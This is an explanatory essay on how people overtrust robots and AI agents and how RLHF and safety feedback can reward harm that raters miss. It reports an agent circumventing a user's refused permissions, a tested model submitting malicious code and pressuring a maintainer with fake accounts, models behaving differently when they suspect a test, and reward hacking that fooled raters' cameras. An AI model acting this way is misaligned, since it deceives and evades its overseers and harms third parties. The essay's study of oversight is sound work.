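Other objections have nothing to do with crashes. KPBS's *UCSD study reveals public remains skeptical about driverless vehicles* reports on an analysis of answers from 4,631 adults on Pew's panel. About 85% expected driverless cars to cost people their jobs, and 46% expected them to widen the gap between rich and poor, while 6% expected them to narrow it. Better-educated and richer people were more willing to ride but also more likely to expect these effects, so worry about jobs doesn't by itself keep people out of the cars. Some people may still refuse to ride because they don't want to put a taxi driver out of work. A better crash record wouldn't address that objection, and counting their refusal as undertrust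 would be wrong.

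## Trusting robots and software agents that are not safe

Someone who refuses to ride in a Waymo on a city street is probably more cautious than its crash record warrants. Other people make the opposite error, overtrust, and rely on a machine that is likely to fail them. Overtrust is hard to study because researchers can't let anyone get hurt, so they stage the danger, plant faults that only they know about, or review real accidents.

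### The mock fire in Georgia

When Paul Robinette and colleagues staged a mock fire at Georgia Tech, all 26 people in the main experiment followed the emergency robot, including the 13 who had just seen it make a mistake. If fewer than 79% of people would follow such a robot, the chance that all 13 would do so is below 5% (0.79¹³ ≈ 0.05). Even this small sample therefore shows that following a robot after seeing it make a mistake is common, at least among people like the volunteers, who were mostly students.

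Robinette and colleagues also ran smaller trials to find out what would stop people from following the robot. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* reports that people questioned the robot only when it made obvious errors during the emergency. Even then, some obeyed when it directed them towards a dark room blocked by furniture. The researchers suggest that people under time pressure came to see the robot as an authority figure. In simulations without a realistic emergency, people did not trust a robot that had made mistakes, so studies in calm conditions may underestimate how much people will rely on a machine in a crisis.

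The researchers concluded that a robot used in dangerous situations must either work perfectly or clearly show when it is malfunctioning, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* But the volunteers may have followed the robot for less alarming reasons, such as sensing that they were in no real danger or thinking that following it was part of the task.

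Following the robot was also not clearly a mistake. In the main experiment it pointed to an exit at the back of the building, and according to Georgia Tech, people in real fires sometimes ignore a nearby exit and head for the door they know. A robot that can't find a conference room might still have the right fire exit in its memory. Following it to the blocked room is much clearer evidence of overtrust, but few people faced that choice.

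A later experiment partly answers the objection that people were only playing along. UC Merced's *Study: People Facing Life-or-Death Choice Put Too Much Trust in AI* describes a simulation in which people made decisions about drone strikes, then heard a robot's unreliable advice and chose again. Their first choices were right about 70% of the time and their final choices about 50%. Participants had seen pictures of civilians and of the devastation after a strike, and interviews suggested that they took the decisions seriously. But nobody told them whether their choices were correct, so they could not learn that the advice was bad.

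### Drivers who stop watching the road

Partial driving automation steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the car in front, but the driver has to watch the road and be ready to take over. In a 2022 survey, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety asked regular users of three such systems whether they were comfortable treating their cars as fully self-driving. Among users of General Motors' Super Cruise, 53% said yes, compared with 42% for Tesla's Autopilot and 12% for Nissan's ProPILOT Assist.

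Crash investigations suggest that some drivers act on their comfort with driving automation. The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's investigation of Autopilot, closed in 2024, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' misuse of the system apparently played a role. In 59 of the crashes it examined, the hazard had been visible for five seconds or more before impact. A car moving at 30 metres per second covers 150 metres in five seconds, but a driver who reacts within one second and brakes at 8 metres per second squared can stop it in about 86 metres.

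These figures don't show how often drivers look away without crashing, or how many of them would have been looking at a phone in an ordinary car. But the agency did point to a gap between what drivers expected of the system and what it could do. Carmakers have changed their systems since the survey, so its percentages may be out of date.

A partly automated car can handle hundreds of motorway trips without trouble, and each one gives the driver another reason to stop watching. People who learn about a rare failure from experience tend to give it too little weight. The car's motion also gives no warning, because a car that hasn't detected a stationary lorry will approach it as steadily as it would drive along an empty road.

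### Agents that work against the user

A software agent gives its user even less warning than a robot, since it has no motion that could alarm anyone. Li and colleagues studied what happens when someone has tampered with the agent. Each of their 303 participants did three of nine tasks, such as choosing a job candidate, preparing a medical report or answering email. The researchers had interfered with what the agent read, what it remembered or the tools it used, so the agent might, for example, favour one candidate or leak private information while appearing to do its job.

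Before the tasks, 75.3% of people felt confident they could spot problems with an AI system. Afterward, the researchers asked whether anything in the agent's output had seemed unusual or questionable, and counted both "yes" and "unsure" as noticing. To count as identifying the attack, a person also had to describe what had gone wrong. The results depended on which of three warnings people received.

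| Warning | Noticed something unusual | Identified the attack |
|---|---|---|
| A disclaimer at the start | 8.6% | 2.7% |
| A reminder beside every reply | 20.0% | Between the other two |
| An alert that interrupted the work | 25.0% | 17.2% |

The 8.6% therefore applies only to people who saw the weakest warning. It also seems to be a share of tasks, not people, because the paper separately reports that 85 of the 303 participants (28%) perceived an attack. Every task contained an attack, so the study can't show how many people would have called an agent's work unusual when there was no attack. The paper's methods section gives group sizes of about 100 people per warning, but its results give 183, 60 and 60. The interrupting alert probably worked best, but the size of its advantage is uncertain.

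People's confidence beforehand did not predict whether they would notice problems. More confident people noticed them in 8.0% of cases and less confident people in 8.9%, a difference well within chance. Knowing that a task was risky didn't help much. People rated the medical task as the most serious, at 4.33 out of 5, but noticed only 7.3% of the attacks in it.

Trust during the task was much more strongly linked to whether people noticed something odd. Those who trusted the agent's work least noticed something in 23% of cases, compared with 7% for everyone else. Li and colleagues treat low trust as protective, but it could instead be a result of noticing something odd. The results for trust measured before the tasks are mixed. People who perceived an attack had started with slightly lower trust (3.68 out of 5, compared with 3.96), but another analysis in the same paper showed no connection.

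Li and colleagues also argue that expertise makes people more vulnerable. With the disclaimer, people with advanced technical skills noticed problems in 6.8% of cases, compared with 9.6% for other users. The gap was similar with the stronger warnings, and on one programming task the experts noticed no problems. The researchers think that experts concentrate on the quality of the output and take the agent's process for granted. That is plausible, but they report no significance test, and gaps of two to four percentage points could easily be due to chance, so it is safer to conclude that technical skill gave no visible protection.

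The alert helped most when people could check the result quickly. It raised the share of people who noticed from 6% to 40% for cover letters and from 10% to 50% for a web search. For travel bookings and email, which took more effort to check, the share rose only from about 8% or 9% to 15%. Only 24% of people said they had noticed the disclaimer, which was the weakest warning.

Many people who missed the attack trusted the agent more afterwards, especially if they had received warnings in the form of reminders or alerts. One said that an alert "improved my overall sense of safety". These people seem to have taken the warnings as evidence that someone was looking after them. Among people who got the interrupting alert, those who missed the attack rated the pleasantness of the session at 4.59 out of 5, compared with 3.96 for those who noticed the attack.

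### How checking declines

Sabotage is probably rare in everyday use. A more common problem is that an agent makes a mistake and hands over work that looks finished. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, first interviewed 12 regular users of AI, some of whom said they stopped checking its work after a run of good results. One said, "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless."

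The researchers then gave 36 people six short programming tasks each, with an agent that wrote the code. In two tasks the code was correct, in two it contained a fault that made an automatic test fail, and in two it contained a fault that the test missed. The researchers had told everyone that the test covered only basic functions. In one of the tasks with a missed fault, the agent's code was supposed to total a customer's charges but ignored refunds.

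People fixed the hidden fault in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). When they missed it, they usually felt sure of the result, and 79% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5. Most of them had made some effort to check, based on a count of how far each attempt got.

| How far people got | Tasks, out of 71 |
|---|---|
| Did some check beyond the automatic test | 65 |
| Checked something relevant to the requirements | 40 |
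| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 35 |
| Recognised the fault from that evidence | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

People fixed the other two faults in different ways, such as reading the code. People most often missed a fault because their checks could not have revealed it, such as rerunning the example supplied with the task or asking the agent whether its code was right. To expose the refund fault, someone had to enter a charge and an equal refund and see whether the total was zero. In five tasks, people produced output that revealed the fault but misread it.

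Skill did help here, with beginners fixing 17% of the hidden faults, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' results, because a programmer can find a bug by reading the code, while tampering with an agent's sources may leave no error in the output that an expert could see. Frequent use of AI agents made no difference. Heart rate and breathing, recorded by a watch, did not distinguish people who caught the fault from people who missed it, so an employer is unlikely to be able to use a wearable sensor to identify who is paying attention.

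A visible failure seemed to make people more careful, but only briefly. People fixed 12 of 24 hidden faults that came immediately after a task in which the test had failed, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The second group contained only six people, and the tasks varied considerably in difficulty, so this evidence is only suggestive. The pattern resembles the driving experiment in which trust fell after a failure and soon recovered.

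Feedback had a larger effect. After the first three tasks, the researchers showed people which of their solutions had worked. The share of hidden faults they fixed then rose from 28% to 51%. The improvement came from better-aimed checks, since people were no more likely than before to do extra ones. Some of the gain may have come from practice. People's confidence hardly changed, averaging 4.17 before the feedback and 4.09 after. Outside a laboratory, users seldom get such feedback, because a hidden fault may not surface for months, if ever.

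#### Plans as proof of conduct

Professional developers rely on similar shortcuts. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers, 12 of them from the same technology company. Several judged an agent's work by the plan it had written beforehand, assuming the agent had followed it. One looked at the plan and said he didn't care what the agent did in between.

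An agent's plan is only evidence of what the agent was going to do, but developers are tempted to rely on it instead of checking the work because they often help to write it. They go over the plan with the agent, correct it and break it into small steps, so they have already put their effort into supervision by the time the agent starts work. One developer estimated that his agent was wrong about its own reasons 10% of the time, and it sounded just as confident in those cases.

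The developers also treated passing tests as proof that the code was right, an assumption that often failed in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment. Some also asked the agent to write the tests. They skimmed summaries of changes and deferred to the agent most when they knew least. One had released a feature in a programming language he hadn't known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line and thought the lines "looked legit". Another gave the same request to two agents and trusted the answer more if they agreed, which helps only if the two don't make the same errors.

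Hardly any of the interviewees watched an agent while it worked, perhaps because they gave it small jobs that finished quickly. The interviews date from the summer of 2025. Agents can now do software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, so there is far more to read afterwards.

#### Approval by habit

Many agents ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners about such requests and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% skimmed them and 21% approved them by default. About a third said they had become less careful over time. Because these figures are self-reported, the true rates of carelessness are probably higher.

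The interviews suggest why. One developer worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the agent kept asking for similar ones and "stopped caring". Another complained that clicking every ten seconds defeated the purpose of being faster. A third developer, who had a three-hour deadline, read nothing and shipped the work once it passed a quick test.

Salerno and colleagues also cite a report that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, approve 93% of its requests. If 95% of requests are harmless, a careful person will approve about 95% of them, so that figure alone doesn't prove that people are careless. To judge that, we need to know how many of the harmful requests they approve. A study by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues describe, provides better evidence. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. When the agent overreached, a person had explicitly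 approved the action in most cases.

Refusing an agent's request may not keep it within the user's limits either. One interviewee turned down several requests from an agent that was fixing a bug. Eventually the agent stopped asking and continued in a different way, and he couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had set. Others had agents that stayed within their permissions but did far more than they wanted, such as changing several projects when asked to change one.

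### When checking less is sensible

Some of this behaviour is reasonable. Dhanorkar and colleagues call the developers' shortcuts necessary adaptations, because agents produce more than anyone could read. Dissanayake and colleagues agree that checking everything would defeat the purpose of delegating. The people they interviewed checked important work more closely and let trivial work through, and one participant in the experiment said he put in less effort because the tasks felt unimportant. The laboratory results may therefore underestimate how well people check when a mistake would have consequences for them.

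A simple calculation shows when a check is worth making. Let *p* be the probability that the work contains a serious fault, *d* the probability that the check finds it, *L* the loss if nobody does, and *c* the cost of checking. The check pays for itself if

*p* × *d* × *L* > *c*

Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in one job out of 50, and a five-minute check catches 40% of such mistakes, about the rate in the programming experiment. The check is worth making only if a missed mistake would do more harm than losing 5/(0.02 × 0.4) = 625 minutes of work, a little over ten hours. It is therefore sensible to let an agent "run wild" on a throwaway demonstration, as one developer described doing to Dhanorkar and colleagues, but probably not to let it send payments unchecked.

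People can get each of these quantities wrong. A run of successes is some evidence that *p* is low, but 20 successes in a row are still compatible with a failure rate of 14%. They are no evidence that *L* is low, because *L* doesn't depend on how reliable the agent has been. People's confidence after missing hidden faults suggests that they may overestimate *d*. If *L* falls on someone else, such as a customer whose data leaks, the user has too little reason to check.

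It is also hard for users to check most carefully where the stakes are highest if the worst failures are the least visible. In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) asked 73 experienced users about 23 ways an agent can fail its user. The failures they rated as more serious, such as bypassing a security control, also tended to be the ones they expected to be harder to notice (the rank correlation between seriousness and expected noticeability was −0.61). The study did not test whether users actually notice these failures, but their expectations are plausible, since flattery appears on the user's screen while a bypassed control may be recorded only in a log that nobody opens.

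People who had experienced a particular kind of agent failure rated it 0.6 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who thought it plausible but had never experienced it. They were also more willing to delegate again. They may have learned that the damage is usually easy to repair, in which case their lower ratings would be well calibrated. But the survey covered only people who still use agents, so it may have missed those who stopped after a disaster.

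### Supervision that helped

Human supervision has some value. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, tested it with "dark patterns", which are web designs that steer people into choices they didn't intend, such as a pre-ticked box to share their data. Twenty-two people worked through 16 websites, each with one dark pattern. They did half the tasks themselves and, for the other half, watched a recording of OpenAI's Operator agent, which they could pause or reject.

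With the agent, people avoided the trick more often on ten of the websites, equally often on four and less often on two. Some gains were large. The share who avoided a pre-ticked box rose from 33% to 80%, and the share who avoided a confusingly worded question rose from 46% to 82%. Supervisors often rejected a run when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them, and this caution protected them even when they hadn't recognised the trick.

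But the experiment compares a supervised agent with a person working alone, not with the same agent left unsupervised, so it can't separate the supervisor's contribution from the agent's. Operator was already good at these tasks. In an earlier test by the same researchers, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. Supervisors scored lowest on those five, between 25% and 82%. On a website that wrongly implied that people had to register, 25% of supervisors avoided registering, compared with 40% of people working alone.

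Watching the agent also narrowed people's attention. They reported noticing no trick in 66% of tasks, compared with 59% when they did the work themselves. Several looked only at the product the agent had chosen, not at the alternatives. Thirteen of the 22 participants had to guess why it had made a choice, and one assumed it had picked the cheapest item. Supervision improved the outcome but made people less aware of the tricks, which could matter more with an agent weaker than Operator.

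These results are compatible with the poor detection rates in the other experiments. Tang and colleagues' participants could reject a run without penalty whenever it made them uneasy, whereas Dissanayake and colleagues' participants had to find and correct a specific error in code. People may be fairly good at stopping an agent that behaves oddly but much worse at finding a fault in work that looks normal.

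### Agreeable tone and fluent explanation

Users also judge a software agent by the way it writes. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), cites research in which people took a fluent style or the presence of citations as a sign that an answer was accurate. Neither sign is reliable, because a language model produces fluent text whether or not its content is true, and a citation helps only if someone opens the source.

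Explanations can have a similar effect with robots. Nayyar, Zoloty and colleagues (2020), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanations during Robot-Guided Emergency Evacuation*, put people in a simulated evacuation where a robot pointed one way and the crowd went another. People were more likely to follow the robot when it gave an explanation. This could save lives if the robot points to the better exit, but it leads more people the wrong way if the robot is mistaken. Alan Wagner, one of the researchers, also worked on the mock fire in Georgia, so the two results are not fully independent.

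Mitchell and colleagues describe research on sycophantic models, which endorse what users say or do more often than other people would. Users preferred these models and trusted them more than less agreeable ones. Mitchell and colleagues also describe an analysis by Sharma and others of real conversations with Claude, Anthropic's model. Users gave favourable ratings to conversations that showed signs of disempowering them, for example by drawing their beliefs or actions away from reality.

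Users may rate an agent favourably without judging it safe. Someone may enjoy a conversation and still check the advice, and a person in distress may value sympathy more than accuracy. The ratings do show, however, that user satisfaction doesn't reliably reveal this kind of harm. This matters beyond a single conversation because developers train models partly on what people say they like.

Users recognise excessive agreement and praise from agents when someone describes them. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, 15 of the 17 people asked about agents that agree too readily had experienced it, as had 13 of the 16 asked about excessive praise. Yet when the survey had earlier asked people to recall a time an agent let them down, nobody mentioned excessive praise. People may not think of praise as a failure, or may not remember it as one.

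### Stated judgement and conduct

A cautious user might ask an agent whether an action is safe, but even a correct answer can be a poor guide to what the agent will do. In Tang and colleagues' tests of agents working alone, two models wrote in their reasoning that a box to share the user's information was already ticked, but left it ticked. One of them also identified a duplicate item in the shopping basket and still went on to pay. Those models date from early 2025, and newer ones are much more capable, but a more serious case from 2026 followed the same pattern.

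In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a cybersecurity test with internet access and without the safeguards that normally limit hacking. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), no harm resulted. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in its own assessment that month.

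The institute then replayed the scenario to find out why the model had attacked. Stating explicitly that the target was a real person with no part in the test did not lower the rate of attacks. When the researchers asked the model about the attack separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. Ignorance of the harm therefore does not fully explain the attacks.

The test conditions were unusual, and an ordinary user would have the safeguards switched on. The replays still show why asking a model about harm is a weak test of its safety. Someone who asked Mythos 5 before giving it work would often have received a reassuring answer. But answering a question about harm is a different task from pursuing a goal partway through a job, and training may have shaped a model's behaviour differently in the two situations.

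Newer Claude models attacked less often in the same scenario, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real work.

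## Training policies on human judgements of safety

Developers use people's judgements to train policies as well as to evaluate them. They show people some of a policy's behaviour, record what people approve of, and adjust the policy to do more of it. If people consistently misjudge some kind of danger, the policy learns to make the same mistake.

### Why developers ask people

It is much harder to write a reward function for how dangerously a car drives than for how quickly it reaches its destination. *Safety through feedback in Constrained RL* (Chirra, Varakantham and Paruchuri, 2024) gives aggressive lane changes and risky overtaking as examples. A formula for these would have to include every nearby vehicle and pedestrian, and people would still disagree about what counts as risky. But people watching a clip can often recognise a dangerous overtake even if they can't define one.

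Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, trained policies on such judgements. A person watches two short clips of the policy's behaviour and picks the better one. A neural network called a reward model learns to predict these choices by giving each clip a score, *R*:

*P*(person prefers clip 1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*R*₁ − *R*₂)))

A clip that scores one point higher should win 73% of comparisons, and one that scores three points higher should win 95%. The policy then trains on these scores by ordinary reinforcement learning, while the person compares new clips. This method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and developers also use it to train language models. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person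 less than an hour. The researchers also spent two hours writing a reward function by hand, but it produced a less elegant backflip.

Developers also use human judgements because formal safety guarantees can make a robot too cautious. A shield with such a guarantee typically has to prevent harm whatever anyone nearby does. If a person in a narrow corridor might step sideways at any moment, the shield may never let the robot pass. In *Human-Feedback Shield Synthesis for Perceived Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Marta, Pek and colleagues (2022) therefore let people decide how cautious the shield should be.

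A shield that assumes the worst case can sometimes help an agent. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), such a shield let an agent in a simple grid world concentrate on its task instead of learning by trial and error what to avoid. Without a shield, agents in a grid with lava learned to do the task reasonably well but kept breaking the safety rule throughout training. However, a crowded corridor may leave no safe moves, unlike a small grid, which leaves plenty.

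### Adjusting a shield to people's ratings

Linard asks whether perceived safety belongs in the reward function or in the shield. If it is part of the reward, a policy can accept a little more danger to finish sooner. A shield prevents this by removing the dangerous actions. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes shields that replace an unsafe action after the policy has chosen it, and shields that give the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. If no action is safe enough, neither kind can work until the developer lowers the safety requirement.

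Marta and colleagues' shield has an adjustable parameter, *θ*. For a robot moving among people, *θ* is the minimum distance it must keep from them. Pek (2022), in *Correcting learned robot policies with human feedback*, explains how two loops find a suitable value:

1. The inner loop trains the policy by reinforcement learning, using only the actions that the current shield allows.
2. The outer loop shows people example runs, which they rate on a scale from "very unsafe" through "fine" to "very safe".
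3. A computer turns each rating into a suggested value of *θ*. A rating of "fine" keeps the current guess, and more extreme ratings move it further.
4. The computer combines the suggestions with its previous estimate and builds a new shield, and the inner loop trains the policy again.

The process stops when a measure of the difference between probability distributions, the KL divergence, is small enough. Keeping a distribution for *θ*, instead of a single value, prevents a few odd ratings from changing the shield too much. If the previous estimate has mean *μ* and variance *τ*², and people's ratings give *n* suggestions with mean *x̄* and variance *σ*², the new estimate is

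new variance = 1 / (*n*/*σ*² + 1/*τ*²)

new mean = new variance × (*μ*/*τ*² + *nx̄*/*σ*²)

Suppose the previous estimate of the minimum distance is 0.6 metres with a variance of 0.04, and four suggestions, each with a variance of 0.08, average 0.9 metres. The new variance is 1/(25 + 50) = 0.013, and the new mean is (15 + 45)/75 = 0.8 metres. The shield's minimum distance therefore moves two thirds of the way towards the average suggestion, and would move further with more suggestions.

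The first tests of the method used simulated raters and a simulated lunar lander. A landing counted as unsafe if the lander used more than 85% of its main engine's power. The estimate converged to the best limit, and the lander learned better with the adjustable shield than without one. When half of the feedback was random, the estimate still converged but took more training.

Marta and colleagues then conducted two user studies with a mobile robot that navigated around people. The loops converged to policies that people perceived as safe, and people could rate several policies at the same time. This shows that ratings can be used to set a shield to a level people are comfortable with, but that level may still be unsafe, because people might accept a distance at which the robot can't stop in time.

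The method limits the damage a mistaken rating can do, because raters control only *θ* and the shield still enforces a measurable distance. A developer could also forbid any value of *θ* below the robot's stopping distance. But someone has to choose the parameter first, and raters who can adjust only a minimum distance can't stop a robot from mixing bleach with ammonia. Because people differ in how much space they want, a single setting will also leave some of them uneasy.

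People can also help repair a shield after deployment. Pek describes work by van Waveren and others in which a robot in a simulated kitchen reports what it was doing when it failed, and a person without technical training suggests a remedy, such as chopping an onion when no chopped onion is available. The suggestion becomes a new rule in the shield. The new rules corrected the failure in every example, but Pek warns that a wrong suggestion can produce a solution that doesn't generalise.

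Later work has used shields to account for people's preferences as well as hazards. In *On the explainability of Deep RL and its improvement through the integration of human preferences*, 26 people found a robot's behaviour more legible when a shield had taken their preferences into account during training than when the robot only gave explanations. Greater transparency also made the robot seem safer. *Increasing perceived safety in motion planning for human-drone interaction* used ratings to adjust a drone's distance and braking. Marta (2025), in *Towards safe, aligned, and efficient reinforcement learning from human feedback*, extended the approach to policies with several goals and looked for ways to ask people fewer questions.

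### Learning a safety cost from labels

A shield like Marta's needs a parameter that someone has already identified. Chirra and colleagues' method, Reinforcement Learning from Safety Feedback (RLSF), learns for itself which situations are unsafe. The designer supplies the reward for the task and a limit on the total safety cost. The policy's objective is to

maximise the expected total reward, subject to expected total cost ≤ *c*ₘₐₓ

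The cost of taking action *a* in state *s* is 1 if this is unsafe and 0 otherwise, but the algorithm isn't given these costs. An evaluator watches a whole run, which the system then divides into segments. The evaluator labels a segment unsafe if anything unsafe happens in it, and safe otherwise.

A label for a long segment doesn't show which moment was dangerous. In principle, the probability that a segment is safe is the product of the probabilities for its individual moments:

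*P*(segment is safe) = ∏ *p*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ)

This product is awkward to train on because it quickly approaches zero. If each moment has a 99% chance of being safe, a segment of 500 moments has less than a 1% chance. RLSF therefore gives every moment the label of its segment and trains an ordinary classifier on the individual moments. With enough data, the classifier's best estimate is

*p*(*s*, *a*) = *d*_safe / (*d*_safe + *d*_unsafe)

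where *d*_safe and *d*_unsafe are how often the moment occurs in safe and unsafe segments. If *p* is below one half, the algorithm treats the moment as unsafe.

Suppose driving past a parked car occurs 40 times in safe segments and 60 times in unsafe ones, where something else went wrong. Then *p* is 0.4, and the policy learns to avoid parked cars unnecessarily. If the labels are correct, the method can't classify an unsafe moment as safe, because unsafe moments never occur in segments labelled safe. Chirra and colleagues prove that, with sufficient feedback, a policy that keeps the learned cost within the limit also keeps the true cost within it.

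To save the evaluator's time, the algorithm asks about a run only if it contains at least *e* novel states. It groups similar states, and a state is novel if no state from its group has appeared in the runs that the evaluator has labelled. The questions become rarer as training goes on, because the policy encounters fewer new situations. In a comparison with about 2,000 questions for each method, this rule worked better than choosing runs at random or choosing the runs about which the classifier was least certain.

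Chirra and colleagues tested RLSF on 11 simulated tasks, and in seven it earned roughly 80% or more of the reward of the best policy trained with the true cost. In one task, a two-legged figure had to run without exceeding a speed limit. RLSF earned a reward of 2,113 and broke the limit 0.06% of the time. One competing method earned 3,032 but broke the limit 59% of the time, and another never broke it but earned only 257.

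The evaluator in these tests was a script that knew the true cost, so the results show how the method performs with perfect labels. In the driving tasks and those with small obstacles, the script also labelled every moment, which would be tedious for a person.

People's labels are likely to depend on what they expect the policy to do next. Poletti, Testolin and Tschiatschek (2023), in *Learning Constraints From Human Stop-Feedback in Reinforcement Learning*, studied supervisors who can stop an agent when it seems about to do something dangerous. They model the probability of a stop as

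*P*(stop) = 1 − exp(−*α* × expected future danger)

where *α* is how cautious the supervisor is and danger in the near future counts more. With *α* = 1, an expected danger of 0.5 gives a 39% chance of a stop, and 2 gives 86%. The researchers asked 100 volunteers when they would stop an agent in nine videos. They compared the answers with the model for four of the videos, and in three of them at least one setting of the model came close to the typical answer. That is a lenient test, but the model does reflect that a person may stop a safe agent because it seems about to crash, or let an unsafe one continue because it seems under control.

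Newer methods collect separate judgements of usefulness and safety. Gong, Varakantham and Kumar (2026), in *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback*, train a policy directly on a fixed set of recorded behaviour. People choose the better of two recorded segments and label each one safe or unsafe. The policy is trained to match these preferences as closely as possible while favouring safe segments over unsafe ones with at least a set level of accuracy. This avoids the errors that can build up when a developer first learns a reward function and a cost function and then trains a policy on both. In simulated driving with feedback from real people, policies trained this way completed more of the task and behaved safely more often than those trained with the other feedback-based methods.

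*Safe RLHF-V* (2025) uses separate ratings of helpfulness and safety for AI models that work with images and text. Under its instructions, raters score helpfulness from 0 to 3 without considering harm, so a plain refusal scores 0 even when refusing is right. With a single overall score, a dangerous answer could still rate well if it were very useful.

### Labelling behaviour that never happened

All these methods have a drawback for physical robots. If people can label only what the robot has done, it must do something dangerous before they can label it unsafe. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, avoid this by asking people about imagined runs. Their method, ReQueST, first learns a simulation of the environment from recorded behaviour. It then searches for imagined runs *τ* that maximise

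*J*(*τ*) + *λ* log *p*(*τ*)

*J* measures how informative a run would be, *p* is how likely the run is according to the learned simulation, and *λ* sets how realistic the runs must be. If *λ* is too low, people may see runs that make no sense, and if it is too high, they see only ordinary ones. The method creates runs for four purposes:

- **Uncertainty:** runs on which several reward models disagree.
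- **High predicted reward:** runs that the reward model rates highly, so that people can catch it approving of bad behaviour.
- **Low predicted reward:** runs that the reward model considers dangerous, so that people can confirm or correct it.
- **Novelty:** runs unlike any that people have already labelled.

In ReQueST, people label each moment good, neutral or unsafe. The agent acts on the reward model in the real environment only once the model is ready. In a simple navigation task with simulated users, ReQueST learned to recognise 100% of unsafe states, and its agent never entered one. The comparison methods learned to recognise none of them, and their agents failed 75% of the time.

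The researchers trained the learned simulation on random actions, which would be dangerous with a real robot arm, though they point out that safe demonstrations by experts could replace them. However, a simulation trained only on safe behaviour may not accurately predict what happens when something goes wrong.

Real people can also provide the labels. In *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback* (2022), human contractors supplied all the data for an agent that collected objects in a three-dimensional world. It behaved unsafely about a tenth as often as an agent trained by standard reinforcement learning. In the more recent *Safe Reward Learning from Human Preferences and Justifications*, a person plays through the learned simulation to create informative runs, then says which of two segments is better and why. The reason could help keep the system from learning the wrong lesson,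 such as to avoid parked cars when the danger was a cyclist behind them.

### How hidden harm earns a better rating

People can label only the harm they notice. Suppose two policies for a kitchen robot sometimes break a glass. Policy A breaks one in 10% of its runs and leaves the pieces in plain view. Policy B breaks one in 20% of its runs, but in three quarters of those runs the pieces end up under a cabinet, where the raters don't see them. Each run earns a reward of 1 if it is harmless and 0 if it isn't.

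| | Policy A | Policy B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a broken glass | 10% | 20% |
| Broken glass that raters see | 10% | 5% |
| Broken glass that raters miss | 0% | 15% |
| Average reward based on ratings | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Average reward based on what happened | 0.90 | 0.80 |

The raters choose B, although it does twice as much harm. More ratings would make the developer more confident in the wrong choice. Showing raters one run from each policy side by side doesn't help either. B's run looks better in 9.5% of pairs (0.10 × 0.95) and A's in 4.5% (0.05 × 0.90), and in the remaining pairs the two runs look equally good.

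This can happen without anyone intending it and without the policy understanding what raters can see. Runs in which the glass slides under the cabinet get better ratings, so training makes the movements that put it there more likely. Raters would have to find more than a third of B's hidden breakages to reverse the choice, since 5% + 15% × ⅓ = 10%.

Hidden harm also undermines RLSF's guarantee, which relies on evaluators labelling every unsafe segment correctly. If they label B's hidden breakages as safe, the learned cost can be lower than the true cost.

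OpenAI's 2017 post describes a similar problem in early experiments with human feedback. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its gripper between the camera and the object, so that the hand only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers fixed this by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth. They could do so because they knew what the raters were missing, and because a fake grasp is obvious from another angle.

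### A formal account of what raters miss

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, give a general theory of such failures. Let *s* be everything that happens in a run and *G*(*s*) its true value. The rater sees only an observation *O*(*s*), such as a camera view or a log, and forms a belief *B* about what probably happened. To the rater, the run is worth

*G*_obs(*s*) = Σ *B*(*s*′ | *O*(*s*)) × *G*(*s*′)

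where the sum covers every run *s*′ that could have happened. Let *J*(*π*) be the average true value of the runs that policy *π* produces, and *J*_obs(*π*) their average value to the rater. Lang and colleagues prove that standard RLHF with unlimited data favours the policy with the highest *J*_obs, even if another has a higher *J*.

The rater can make two kinds of error about a run:

overestimation = max(0, *G*_obs(*s*) − *G*(*s*))

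underestimation = max(0, *G*(*s*) − *G*_obs(*s*))

Averaged over a policy's runs, overestimation minus underestimation equals *J*_obs − *J*. Suppose the raters' favourite policy has a higher *J*_obs than the truly best policy but a lower *J*. Its *J*_obs − *J* is then larger, so raters must overestimate it more than the truly best policy, underestimate it less, or both.

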